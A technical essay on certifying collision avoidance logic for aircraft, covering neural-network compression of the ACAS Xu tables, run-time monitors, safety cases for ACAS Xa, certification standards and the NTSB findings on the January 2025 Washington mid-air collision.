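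Even this comparison favours the safety nets, because the original tables store a value for every advisory, whereas Christensen and colleagues trained their networks only to pick the best one. A table of best advisories needs just one byte per grid point, or about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, so both safety nets are larger than the plain tables that could replace them. The compact format would bring the VCAS safety net below 35 MiB, but storing one of nine advisories takes only half a byte, which would reduce the plain table to about 17 MiB.

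Storing only the advisory for each of the 120 million situations in the prototype ACAS Xu table would take 120 MB at one byte each, or 45 MB at three bits each, since three bits can distinguish five advisories. Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 MB would run on older aircraft computers. The main reason to use a network is therefore to keep the cost of every advisory, which ACAS X needs when the intruder's position is uncertain or when there are several intruders.

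### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe the combined system as 100% correct across the discretised input space. This is true at the grid points by construction, however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs a larger safety net.

The system rounds any situation between grid points to the nearest one. The HCAS grid has a point every 9 degrees of bearing, so with an intruder 9,000 ft away, positions up to 1,400 ft apart can count as the same situation. That is nearly three times the 500 ft limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Christensen and colleagues say that the original tables instead average the costs at the surrounding grid points. ACAS X generally works this way, but the ACAS Xu prototype table that Julian and colleagues compressed used the nearest grid point, as did the VCAS table. Rounding therefore changes nothing for those two tables,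 but it can change the advisory from a table that averages wherever neighbouring grid points have different advisories.

The guarantee also covers only the top advisory. Suppose the tracker considers two situations equally likely, and the costs of turning are as follows:

| | Left, table | Right, table | Left, network | Right, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Situation B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
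| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The network and the table both give the same turn the lowest cost in each situation, so the safety net would store no correction. But averaging the costs over the situations leads to a right turn with the table and a left turn with the network. A safety net would have to limit the errors in the costs themselves to guarantee the choice under uncertainty. The 2026 networks don't output costs, so they can't be used this way.

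A safety net that copies the table also copies its faults. Jeannin and colleagues found unsafe advisories in prototype ACAS Xa tables, and a safety net would reproduce each one. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) lists more general drawbacks of the ACAS Xu specification, including the artificial grid and the assumption of a single intruder. The safety net would also give the same alerts as the table, including needless ones, except where rounding changes them.

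Size may be the hardest limit. HCAS allows one speed for each aircraft, while the ACAS Xu standard covers 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range on a similar grid would take about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792. If the networks still erred at 0.35% of points, each would need 4.2 million corrections. Each correction would take 21 bytes to store five coordinates and an advisory, so 40 networks would need about 3.5 GB, nearly as much as the table they were meant to replace. A coarser grid would need much less. Christensen and colleagues present their figures as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate for certified equipment.

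They also argue that checking every point meets several of the European regulator's objectives for machine learning. Members of the 2021 team later built an assurance argument around their own design in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022).

### Optimising one setting of a simple rule

Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, leave the choice of manoeuvre to a "trusted resolution logic", a rule short enough for a regulator to read. For each of a fixed set of headings, the rule calculates how close the intruder would come if both aircraft flew straight. It discards the headings that would bring the aircraft closer than a separation distance D, then picks the remaining one closest to the direction of the drone's destination.

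Suppose an intruder is 3,000 ft ahead and 300 ft to the right, flying the opposite way at twice the drone's speed. The drone has to turn left by about 12 degrees if D is 500 ft, and by about 42 degrees if D is 1,000 ft. A large D protects against an intruder that turns unexpectedly, but it makes the drone swerve around aircraft that would have passed safely.

The computer's only task is to choose D in each situation, from five values between 500 and 2,000 ft. Sunberg and colleagues found a policy for this by approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the value of each situation from simulated samples instead of calculating it for a full grid. They then compared three designs in simulations, counting any turn away from the planned path as a deviation. For a risk ratio of 5%, the results were:

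| Design | Deviations compared with direct optimisation |
|---|---|
| Computer chooses the turn directly | Baseline |
| Simple rule, computer chooses D | 18% more |
| Simple rule, fixed D | 31% more |

The 18% is a rare direct measurement of the extra needless manoeuvres a readable rule causes, but it may not carry over to real traffic. The simulations covered only the horizontal plane, with perfect sensors, constant speeds and a single intruder that never reacted. The intruder's random turns were also generated in the same way as in the optimisation.

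The "trusted" rule guarantees separation only if the intruder flies straight, and the simulated intruders did not. At a risk ratio of 5%, one in twenty of the encounters that would otherwise have ended in an NMAC still did. The optimised policy also selected the smallest D in most situations, which leaves no margin beyond the NMAC limit. If no heading keeps the required distance, the rule chooses the one that keeps the aircraft furthest apart, and no other system backs it up.

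The design does limit how strangely the drone can behave. A badly chosen D makes the drone turn too little or too much, but it still follows a rule that people can inspect.

### Overruling the network in flight

A run-time monitor leaves the network in control until the network is about to do something unsafe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this approach as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, and the standards body ASTM has published recommendations for it. Military aircraft already apply the idea to human pilots. Auto GCAS, an automatic system without machine learning, takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

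In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) applied a monitor to the 45 prototype networks. The monitor checks each network's ranking of the five advisories against nine of the ten published properties. It can't enforce property 1, which limits the size of a cost and not its rank. If a ranking breaks a property, the monitor reorders the advisories, changing the network's order as little as possible. For example, when property 3 requires a turn and the network prefers "clear of conflict", the monitor moves a turn to the top.

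All 45 networks then satisfied the nine properties, although 36 had violated at least one before. The monitor added about a quarter of a millisecond per advisory. Leino and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed at 100%, but this is weak evidence about needless alerts, because they treated the original networks' answers as correct and none of their test points required a change of the top advisory.

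A monitor is also only as good as its rules. One that enforced property 3, for example, would require a turn too late to help. The regions that Jeannin and colleagues proved safe would make stronger rules, but a strict rule can cause many needless interventions. A monitor based on their first test would have replaced the table's advisory in 8% of states, compared with at most 0.14% for the test that allows for later corrections.

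### Choosing when to take over

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies this trade-off on a six-rotor drone whose fallback is to cut the motors and open a parachute. The training program gives a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. If α is 0.1 and there is no time to wait, opening the parachute is worthwhile whenever the drone would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of leaving the area. Just above that threshold, almost nine in ten openings are needless, and each one ends the flight. A higher α saves more flights but lets the drone leave the area more often.

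Lazarus and colleagues trained the switch by reinforcement learning but restricted it to a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as speed, wind and the direction of the nearest boundary. A neural network might have made better decisions, but engineers would then have had to verify another network. The simple switch still outperformed one designed by hand.

Waiting too long is dangerous because the fallback needs time to work. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a safety controller may take over too late to keep the system safe. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, five seconds from losing horizontal separation. If the ownship immediately starts a standard climb, it gains only 86 ft in that time, less than the 100 ft it needs. The monitor therefore has to act while the aircraft is still in the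 recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. Calculating that set requires a model of both aircraft, with the same assumptions about the intruder that limit closed-loop proofs.

### When the fallback is wrong

Lazarus and colleagues assume that the fallback is safe, which is reasonable for a drone that must stay inside a boundary. In a collision encounter, a drone under a parachute could drift into the intruder's path and be unable to move out of it.

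Some designs add another layer for such cases. In the flight controller that *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) examines, a monitor replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. A separate monitor checks the aircraft's position and can hand control to a human safety pilot, who can also take over at any time. The pilot is a weaker safeguard in the last seconds before a collision, since pilots commonly take five seconds or more to respond to an advisory. Extra layers also don't help against a tracking error if they all rely on the same estimate of the intruder's position.

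Even a sensible override can cause harm in situations its designers did not anticipate. ACAS X, for example, temporarily blocks reversals by the priority aircraft, which can help when both crews follow their advisories but increases the risk when the other crew ignores its advisory. Engineers therefore have to simulate the network and its overrides together, and include encounters in which the override is the wrong choice.

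## Writing the safety case for the replacement

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Simulations, searches and proofs each supply part of the evidence for replacing TCAS II, but none justifies the decision alone. The safety case connects them so that a regulator can see which evidence supports each conclusion and where the argument depends on an assumption.

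Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists its six main elements. A goal is a claim to establish, and a strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one. A solution is the evidence at the end of a branch. The other three are context, assumptions, and justifications, which explain why a claim or step is acceptable.

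For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the top claim could be that it is acceptably safe as a replacement for TCAS II in European airspace. The context would name the exact version of the logic and the traffic it will meet. The top claim then depends on five others:

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new logic is at least as safe as the old in representative traffic | Simulations of both systems in the same encounters | The encounter model resembles real traffic | A common type of encounter, missing from the model, in which the new logic does worse |
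| It adds no unacceptable new hazards | Counts of collisions the system causes, stress tests, searches for failures, proofs | The tests and searches cover the situations that matter | A plausible encounter in which an advisory turns a safe pass into a collision |
| It works alongside old equipment | Simulations of mixed pairs, tests of coordination messages and radio use | Both units send and obey the standard messages | Mixed pairs that do worse than two aircraft with TCAS II |
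| Pilots can follow it | Flight trials, recordings of how crews respond | Crews in service respond like crews in trials | Late, wrong or missing responses that cancel the benefit |
| The delivered software matches what engineers evaluated | Standard test cases, independent implementations | The tests would reveal any difference that matters | A tracking error or a different advisory in the delivered unit |

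All five have to hold. A system that halved the risk in simulation would still be a poor replacement if it disrupted the TCAS II units on other aircraft.

### The evidence for ACAS Xa

The fullest published case for ACAS Xa is EUROCONTROL's 2022 validation report, which compares it with TCAS II in encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The analysts set two conditions for accepting the new system: no deterioration on average, and no serious deterioration in any area they examined. They therefore looked mainly for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse. They compare this to looking for black swans, since an unsuccessful search makes a problem less likely but cannot rule it out. This approach was sensible, because a study designed only to confirm the average improvement could easily have missed the vertical chases in which ACAS Xa did worse.

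The search found several possible new hazards. In encounters with unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before the resolution advisory in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS II. It also caused more deviations of over 300 ft, which could bring an aircraft close to a third one. Fewer than 1% of encounters with an advisory involve a second intruder, so EUROCONTROL expects the extra deviations to cause less than one additional advisory in 12 million flight hours. That estimate could be too low in more crowded airspace. The analysts had too few European recordings to model encounters with several aircraft, so they used American simulations instead.

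The analysts simulated mixed pairs, in which one aircraft had ACAS Xa and the other TCAS II. Without sensor noise, the risk ratio was below 0.2% and did not differ significantly from that of two TCAS II aircraft. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, however, mixed pairs did significantly worse. With sensor noise, this difference could make mixed pairs worse over the whole airspace if the intruder did not broadcast its position by ADS-B. The evidence for this claim is therefore weaker than it appears from the overall average.

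According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS Xa chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS II, so the safety case's claim about pilots starts from manoeuvres they already know. But crews often depart from the expected response. SESAR JU's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* examines one remedy, which is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. This replaces an assumption about people with one about equipment, which is easier to test. Where pilots still fly the manoeuvre, EUROCONTROL wants their training to explain that some very close encounters will produce no advisory.

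The table makes it easier to show that the delivered software is correct. Manufacturers no longer have to translate a large set of rules into code, because the standard supplies the table and the code for using it. EUROCONTROL's versions, in two programming languages, both passed all the standard's tests. Manufacturers have more freedom in how they track other aircraft, so two units with identical tables could still give different advisories. Each manufacturer therefore has to show that its own tracking software works.

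### Why service experience cannot carry the case

Operating the new system and counting collisions would avoid most of these assumptions, but it would take far too long. Jet transports have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and Katz and colleagues put world jet traffic at 75 million hours a year.

If the true rate is r per hour, the probability of no collision in n hours is e⁻ʳⁿ. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n hours without a collision show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. To show that the new system is no worse than today's rate, n must be

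3 × 650 million = 1.95 billion hours

This is 26 years of world jet traffic without a collision, assuming every jet has the new system from the first day. If only a tenth of the traffic used it, the demonstration would take 260 years.

Even then, a system exactly as safe as today's would probably fail the test, because about three collisions would be expected in those 26 years and the chance of none would be only 5%. A system with a tenth of today's collision rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. After one collision, the required period would grow to about 41 years.

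A run without accidents can prove little. Before the Washington collision in January 2025, no jet transport anywhere had been in a mid-air collision for nine years. At the current collision rate and traffic level, a gap that long has about a 35% chance of occurring, and at twice the collision rate it would still have about a 12% chance. Even a longer gap would not show how much the system contributed compared with controllers and airspace design.

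Service experience is much more useful for measuring common events. At the rates in EUROCONTROL's study, a million flight hours would produce about 135 advisories from TCAS II and 53 from ACAS Xa, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Airlines could therefore confirm the reduction in alerts fairly soon and learn how crews respond.

Light aircraft collide often enough to make a direct count more practical. Katz and colleagues give a rate of about one collision per 4 million flight hours for general aviation in the United States, so a collision-free demonstration would take about 12 million hours.

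For airliners, the evidence on collisions has to come from simulation. The 30 billion flight hours in EUROCONTROL's study equal 400 years of world jet traffic at today's level, but they are evidence only if the simulated encounters are realistic.

### Better than TCAS, or safe enough?

A safety case can compare the new system with the old one or with an absolute target. The previous upgrade, from TCAS II version 7.0 to 7.1, had a case of each kind.

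In a 2009 study, MIT Lincoln Laboratory concluded that keeping the existing version carried more risk than upgrading, and that the new "level off" instruction would not reduce safety in crowded airspace. The laboratory and an FAA technical centre had earlier tested the revised reversal rule in encounters designed to expose its limits.

A European analysis used an absolute target, the tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment. According to FlightGlobal, it found that the weaknesses in version 7.0 exposed aircraft in Europe to a risk equivalent to one mid-air collision every three years, which was more than 25 times that rate.

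The comparison is more reliable because many uncertain quantities cancel out. The collision rate can be written as

collisions per hour = close encounters per hour × P(NMAC given a close encounter) × P(collision given an NMAC)

Changing the collision avoidance system mainly affects the middle term. If an analyst overestimates the number of close encounters threefold, the estimated collision rates of both systems are three times too high, but their ratio is still right. The error remains in an absolute estimate. EUROCONTROL's 2022 report, for example, estimates that Europe would have one collision every three years without TCAS II. The earlier analysis gave the same figure for aircraft carrying version 7.0. The traffic and models had changed between the two, but it is hard to see how both figures could be accurate.

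However, a comparison can make a poor system look acceptable. A new version with 10% less risk than version 7.0 would have passed, even though it would still have exceeded the tolerable rate more than twentyfold. A comparison can also make a small problem look serious. In 12 million flight hours of EUROCONTROL's recordings, ACAS Xa alerted six slowly climbing or descending aircraft that were about to level off 1,000 ft from another, whereas TCAS II alerted one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would allow 120 false or misleading alerts in that many hours of cruising flight, and 1,200 in the same number of hours near airports.

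If the new system is clearly safer than the old one, delaying it to meet an absolute target leaves passengers at greater risk. The target is still useful for deciding whether the new system needs further improvement. Most unmanned aircraft have never carried TCAS II, so a safety case for ACAS Xu has no natural predecessor as a baseline. It could instead use fixed limits on the risk ratio, such as those that ICAO sets for systems equivalent to TCAS.

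### When the average improves but some encounters get worse

ACAS Xa reduced the overall risk in EUROCONTROL's simulations, but it missed the SESAR criterion that at least 95% of very close encounters should trigger a corrective advisory. Of the 86 recorded encounters of this kind, 13 triggered no corrective advisory from ACAS Xa, while the criterion allowed at most 4.

European and American standards groups agreed to accept the missing advisories in return for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. The decision seems reasonable because the simulations showed no substantial effect on safety and SESAR had written the criteria to guide development, not to decide on deployment. But a limit gives less protection if people can waive it after seeing the result. A safety case should record the missed limit and the reason for accepting it, so that people can revisit the decision in light of later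 evidence.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. An airline passenger climbs and descends through every altitude band, so a larger gain in one band can make up for a small loss in another. This is less true for the pilot of a light aircraft without ADS-B who flies mainly between 5,000 and 13,500 ft. In simulations with sensor noise, ACAS Xa had 39% more risk than TCAS II against intruders without ADS-B in this band. The statistical confidence was 94%, just short of EUROCONTROL's usual threshold, and the analysts used the highest noise that the standards allow. Still, the people most exposed to this possible increase would get little of the benefit at other altitudes.

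Counting induced NMACs does not fully solve the problem, because the count compares the new system with no system. If two aircraft are on course for an NMAC that TCAS II would prevent and ACAS Xa would not, the standard count classifies the NMAC as unresolved risk, even though replacing TCAS II caused it.

Suppose TCAS II leaves 49 NMACs in a set of encounters and ACAS Xa leaves 40. The new system may have prevented nine of the 49 and caused no new failures, or prevented 29 and failed in 20 encounters that TCAS II would have resolved. The risk ratio is the same in both cases, but the second needs much more explanation. Analysts can count the prevented NMACs and the new failures by running both systems in the same encounters. A safety case for a replacement should report both counts and describe the worst of the new failures.

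### Is the table the right specification?

Replacing the table with a neural network requires a further argument. Damour and colleagues outline one in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* for their hybrid controller, which combines networks with a safety net of stored table entries. The full case has about 120 elements. The 2021 version uses a notation related to GSN that also includes "defeaters", circumstances in which a conclusion might be false. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Christensen and colleagues say the later version uses GSN.

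The central claim is that the controller agrees with the ACAS Xu table. Christensen and colleagues summarise the reasoning: if the table is the formal specification, exact agreement amounts to an exhaustive check of the requirements.

Checking the new controller against the table has advantages over checking a few properties chosen by hand. Damour and colleagues object that the ten published properties of the prototype networks have no explicit link to the collision avoidance standard. The table gives an answer at every grid point, so engineers do not have to guess which situations matter. If the new controller behaved identically to the table in flight, all the simulations and flight trials of the table would also count as evidence for the controller.

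The table is a solution to a problem that may not fully capture the requirement to prevent collisions without too many alerts. A replacement that copied the table perfectly would also copy any unsafe advisories in it. TCAS II version 7.0, which used hand-written rules, had a similar problem. Its reversal fault was in the specified logic, so a unit that followed the specification perfectly would have had the fault too.

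Agreement with the table can also be too strict a test. If two turns have almost the same score, choosing the one the table didn't choose may do no harm, but it counts as an error just like a turn towards the intruder. A network would also fail the test if it avoided one of the table's mistakes.

But in about 13% of the boxes between grid points, the check accepts more than one advisory, so the evidence does not carry over automatically. These boxes lie along the borders between advisories, where a small difference can change when an alert begins or which way the aircraft turns.

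Damour and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Because networks are opaque, they add simulations that compare the hybrid controller with the standardised table in flight, though they note that agreement with the table could be considered sufficient because authorities have accepted it. They also include a defeater for the possibility that the standardised data are not enough to demonstrate conformity.

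The table is a good specification for showing that the delivered software matches what engineers evaluated, but showing that the evaluated logic is safe requires separate evidence from encounters, searches and proofs. If that evidence reveals a fault in the table, engineers should correct it before training a network to copy the table. The 2022 version of the argument also depends on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, and according to its disclaimer, parts of the argument may have to change when the standard is final.

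### Statistical certificates or proofs

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in two stages. First, an authority sets a threshold for the acceptable failure probability and specifies which inputs it covers. Then a statistical tool estimates an upper limit on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if this limit does not exceed the threshold. Separating the stages stops a developer from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. A strict version of this rule would have rejected ACAS Xa for missing the SESAR criteria, even though the system reduced overall risk, so the authority would have to choose its thresholds carefully.

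The statistical tool, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input and each time records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. It then uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

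Levy and Perl argue that formal proof cannot handle networks with more than a few thousand units and needs access to their weights, whereas RoMA needs only their outputs. In a comparison on ACAS Xu networks with 300 units, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

These advantages matter less for collision avoidance, because the manufacturer has the networks' weights and the networks are small enough for the best verification tools. The accuracy is also hard to apply to aviation's strictest targets, such as the limit of one failure in a billion hours that Levy and Perl cite for flight control. If the 1% is a difference in percentage points, it is ten million times larger than a probability of one in a billion.

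The normal curve is especially unreliable for such rare events. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the average score, the curve gives a probability of about one in a billion of exceeding it, but that probability is about 25 times higher if the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate. Real scores may also be extreme more often than a normal curve predicts, and the samples may contain too few extreme scores to show this.

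gRoMA's margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume a normal curve. For 95% confidence that an average of values between 0 and 1 is within t of the truth, it requires about

n = 1.84 / t²

samples. A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 samples, but a margin of one in a billion takes nearly 2 × 10¹⁸. The margin also covers only the averaging, so it cannot correct an error in the individual RoMA estimates.

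The result is also a probability of a wrong output, not of a collision, so engineers would still have to simulate encounters.

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, however rare, but its yes-or-no result doesn't give a collision rate. Proofs are therefore suited to claims that something never happens, such as the network contradicting the table, while statistics are suited to the claim that the new logic is on average at least as safe as the old.

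A safety case can combine proof with random simulation. Suppose a proof rules out NMACs in encounters that make up 99.9% of traffic, and 3,000 random simulations of the remaining 0.1% produce none. With 95% confidence, the NMAC probability in that remainder is below about one in 1,000, so the overall probability is below about one in a million. Random simulation alone would need about 3 million encounters without an NMAC to show the same. But the 0.1% comes from the encounter model, and if the true share is 1%, the limit is ten times too low.

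## Getting the logic certified and watching it in service

A committee first agrees on a standard for a collision avoidance system's logic. Aviation authorities then approve each manufacturer's equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft, and governments decide whether operators may or must carry it. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, has been going through this process since 2013. The process works well for a fixed table but poorly for a trained neural network, and regulators are still writing the rules that would apply to a network.

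### From a committee's standard to an approved unit

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe usually publish collision avoidance standards jointly, so that the same equipment is acceptable in both places. Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions. Katz and colleagues explain that the designers regularly present their safety and alerting results to the committees, and that other organisations often run their own evaluations. The committees finished the first ACAS Xa standard in 2018, after five years of work.

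The standard prescribes both the logic and the performance a unit must achieve. For TCAS II, it gives the logic in pseudocode, an informal notation that each manufacturer turns into a program. For ACAS X, it contains code in the programming language Julia, together with the logic table.

| Step | Main document for ACAS Xa | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus standard | RTCA DO-385A, EUROCAE ED-256 | How the logic works and which tests a unit must pass |
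| Equipment approval | FAA Technical Standard Order C219 (TSO-C219) | Whether a manufacturer's unit meets the standard |
| Installation approval | Type certificate, or a supplement to one | Whether the unit works properly on a particular type of aircraft |
| International acceptance | ICAO Annex 10, Volume IV | What member countries agree to recognise |

Authorities also standardise how pilots and controllers respond to advisories. Pilots must give an advisory priority over a controller's instruction. Once controllers learn that an aircraft is responding to an advisory, they must stop giving it instructions for separating it from other traffic.

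### Why a fixed table suits the software rules

Airborne software normally has to meet the DO-178C standard, which sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Its central principle is traceability, which means developers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

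Developers must also show how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

The lookup program in an ACAS X unit can meet these demands because it is easy to specify. It finds the grid points around the current situation, averages their costs, adds the online costs and picks the advisory with the lowest total cost. An engineer can link each step to particular lines of code.

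The table is treated as data, which DO-178C lets developers verify separately, provided that the code handles any correctly formatted table properly. A manufacturer therefore has to show that its unit contains the same numbers as the standard, which it can do by comparing two files, and that the unit gives the expected outputs in the standard's test cases. It doesn't have to explain why the table assigns 0.31 to a climb in some situation.

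None of this shows that 0.31 is a good value. A table containing a dangerous advisory would pass just as easily. Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because a few lookups can execute every line of the program while reading a tiny fraction of the table's millions of entries.

The evidence for the numbers comes from the simulations, searches and flight trials that the committees considered before publishing the standard. This division of labour is efficient because one thorough evaluation serves every manufacturer, but any fault the evaluation misses will be present in every unit.

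### Why a trained network suits them badly

A network the size of the ACAS Xu prototypes has about 13,300 weights. No single weight implements the requirement to turn away from an intruder ahead, and changing one can alter the costs the network outputs in many situations. An engineer can trace the code that multiplies and adds, but this does not show that the network meets the requirement, because the same code would run a network trained to steer towards the intruder.

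Coverage measures are even less informative about a network than about a table. A short loop can calculate all 300 hidden units of a prototype network, and a single test would execute every line of that loop. Some of the 300 sums would almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the same test would also cover both outcomes of the decision to replace negative sums with zero. Coverage would then reach 100% after one test, although the units can in principle be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

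In machine learning, training examples specify much of the behavior that people would ordinarily set out in written requirements before coding, so a gap in the data has the same effect as a missing requirement. DO-178C has no objectives for judging whether training data are complete or representative.

This matters less for networks that imitate the table, because a committee has already accepted the answers they learn from. The requirements for a network trained by reinforcement learning are much harder to review because they are spread across the simulator and the penalties.

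The difficulty of certifying a network depends partly on who is responsible for its weights. If a future standard published the weights, as the present one publishes a table, manufacturers could copy and check them in much the same way, and the committee would have to decide whether the network was safe. A manufacturer that trains its own network has to make the case for its safety itself.

Christensen and colleagues cite projects that fitted machine learning into the conventional process up to level C, for uses such as recognising runway signs. They conclude that the usual verification methods are not enough at levels A and B. They also cite a review of certification methods, which found that formal proof, run-time monitoring and restrictions on the system's design each satisfy only some of the objectives. A wrong advisory can lead to a collision, so a network that chose advisories would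 probably need a stricter level than C.

### Europe's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's concept paper on machine learning adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For a network that imitates the ACAS Xu table, the main steps would be roughly these:

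1. Define the operational design domain, which is the range of distances, angles, speeds and other conditions in which the network may operate.
2. Collect the data, check that they cover the whole domain, and divide them between training and testing.
3. Train the network and verify the result on the developer's computers.
4. Convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft, and verify it again, because the conversion can change how the processor rounds numbers.
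5. Test the complete system against its original requirements.

The process also calls for an independent check of the data and the learning.

Christensen and colleagues say the objectives particularly emphasise how well the trained model represents what it should have learned. One objective is a measurable bound on generalisation, the network's performance on inputs outside its training data. Suppose a network gives the wrong advisory in 1% of its training examples and 3% of new ones. The gap is two percentage points, and the developer has to show, with a stated level of confidence, how large the gap could be across the domain.

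Such a bound usually describes an average, so a network could have a small gap and still make many of its errors at close range.

Another objective is to verify the network against its requirements, which here means comparing it with the table as a formal specification. The developer must also show that the network behaves stably across the whole domain, including at its edges and in unusual combinations of conditions. A tiny change of input can switch the advisory at the border between two advisories, so a workable stability requirement would require only that the new advisory is also acceptable.

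According to the concept paper, no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct for every input in a potentially large range. Networks with rounded inputs are an exception, so safety nets fit the objectives unusually well, at least when the system is small enough to check in full.

### Guidance that is still unfinished

EASA's concept paper is guidance, not law. Issue 02, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA has since drafted a proposed Issue 03, and in November 2025 it opened its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation to public comment.

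A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering standards body, is writing a process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It is meant to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves for trained models. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance offers principles but no detailed objectives that a manufacturer could meet one by one. It usefully distinguishes learned systems, whose behaviour stays fixed in service, from learning systems, which keep changing. The networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table are learned systems. They are much easier to certify because engineers can test the same network that will fly.

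A manufacturer seeking approval for a collision avoidance neural network today would probably have to negotiate much of the required evidence with the authority case by case. ACAS Xa avoided this by keeping its lookup table.

### Approved, but not yet flying

ACAS Xa has had a standard since 2018, but airlines were not using it at the start of 2026. The NTSB's final report on the Washington collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), states that no operational ACAS Xa system had entered service. Bianco's trade article is therefore wrong to say that the system has been operational on commercial aircraft for years.

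The wait for European acceptance delayed the system for several years. According to the NTSB, Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment that could not be certified for European airspace. On 17 February 2025, the European Commission (2025) signed the regulation admitting ACAS Xa, and it took effect on 10 March, according to FlightGlobal. EASA explained in its draft of the regulation that ACAS Xa was the only member of the family shown to be equivalent to TCAS II version 7.1 in European airspace. ACAS Xu and sXu have their own standards, but operators can't use either system to meet the European requirement for large aeroplanes.

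Airlines are not legally required to switch. The United States requires TCAS II on turbine-powered airliners above 33,000 pounds, while the European rule accepts either system. In March 2022 the FAA withdrew TSO-C119e, its approval standard for TCAS II equipment, so manufacturers can no longer certify new TCAS II designs in the United States. They may keep producing existing designs indefinitely and would have to change over only if parts became unavailable.

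The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. EUROCONTROL found similar figures for European traffic. An airline has to weigh these benefits against the cost of replacing equipment that works and remains legal. The jet in the Washington collision still carried TCAS II version 7.0, more than sixteen years after the standard for version 7.1 appeared.

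### What the Washington collision showed about the logic

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 ft above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB attributed the accident to many failures, including the design of the helicopter route, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and weaknesses in the FAA's handling of known risks.

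Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented the NTSB's findings on the aircraft systems. The old version of TCAS II did not affect the outcome, because the system does not issue resolution advisories so close to the ground. It withholds them below 1,100 ft in a climb and 900 ft in a descent, to limit needless alerts near airports. The jet's crew received only a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision, and had to look at a display to locate the helicopter.

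NTSB investigators simulated what other equipment on the jet would have done:

| Equipment on the jet | Warning | Time before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II, as fitted | Traffic advisory | About 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xa | Traffic advisory | About 28 seconds |
| ADS-B In with spoken alerts | Helicopter's direction, relative height and distance | 59 seconds, and again at 35 seconds |

ADS-B In equipment receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast by ADS-B Out. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but its transponder was replying to radar, and ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In. According to the NTSB, the first alert would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." Pilots learn from such an alert where to look, but not how to manoeuvre.

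With ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II, the crew would therefore have had about eight more seconds but still no manoeuvre to fly, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits. In the development version that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe, the limit is one of the online costs, which people set and the optimisation does not include, so better optimisation alone would not have changed it.

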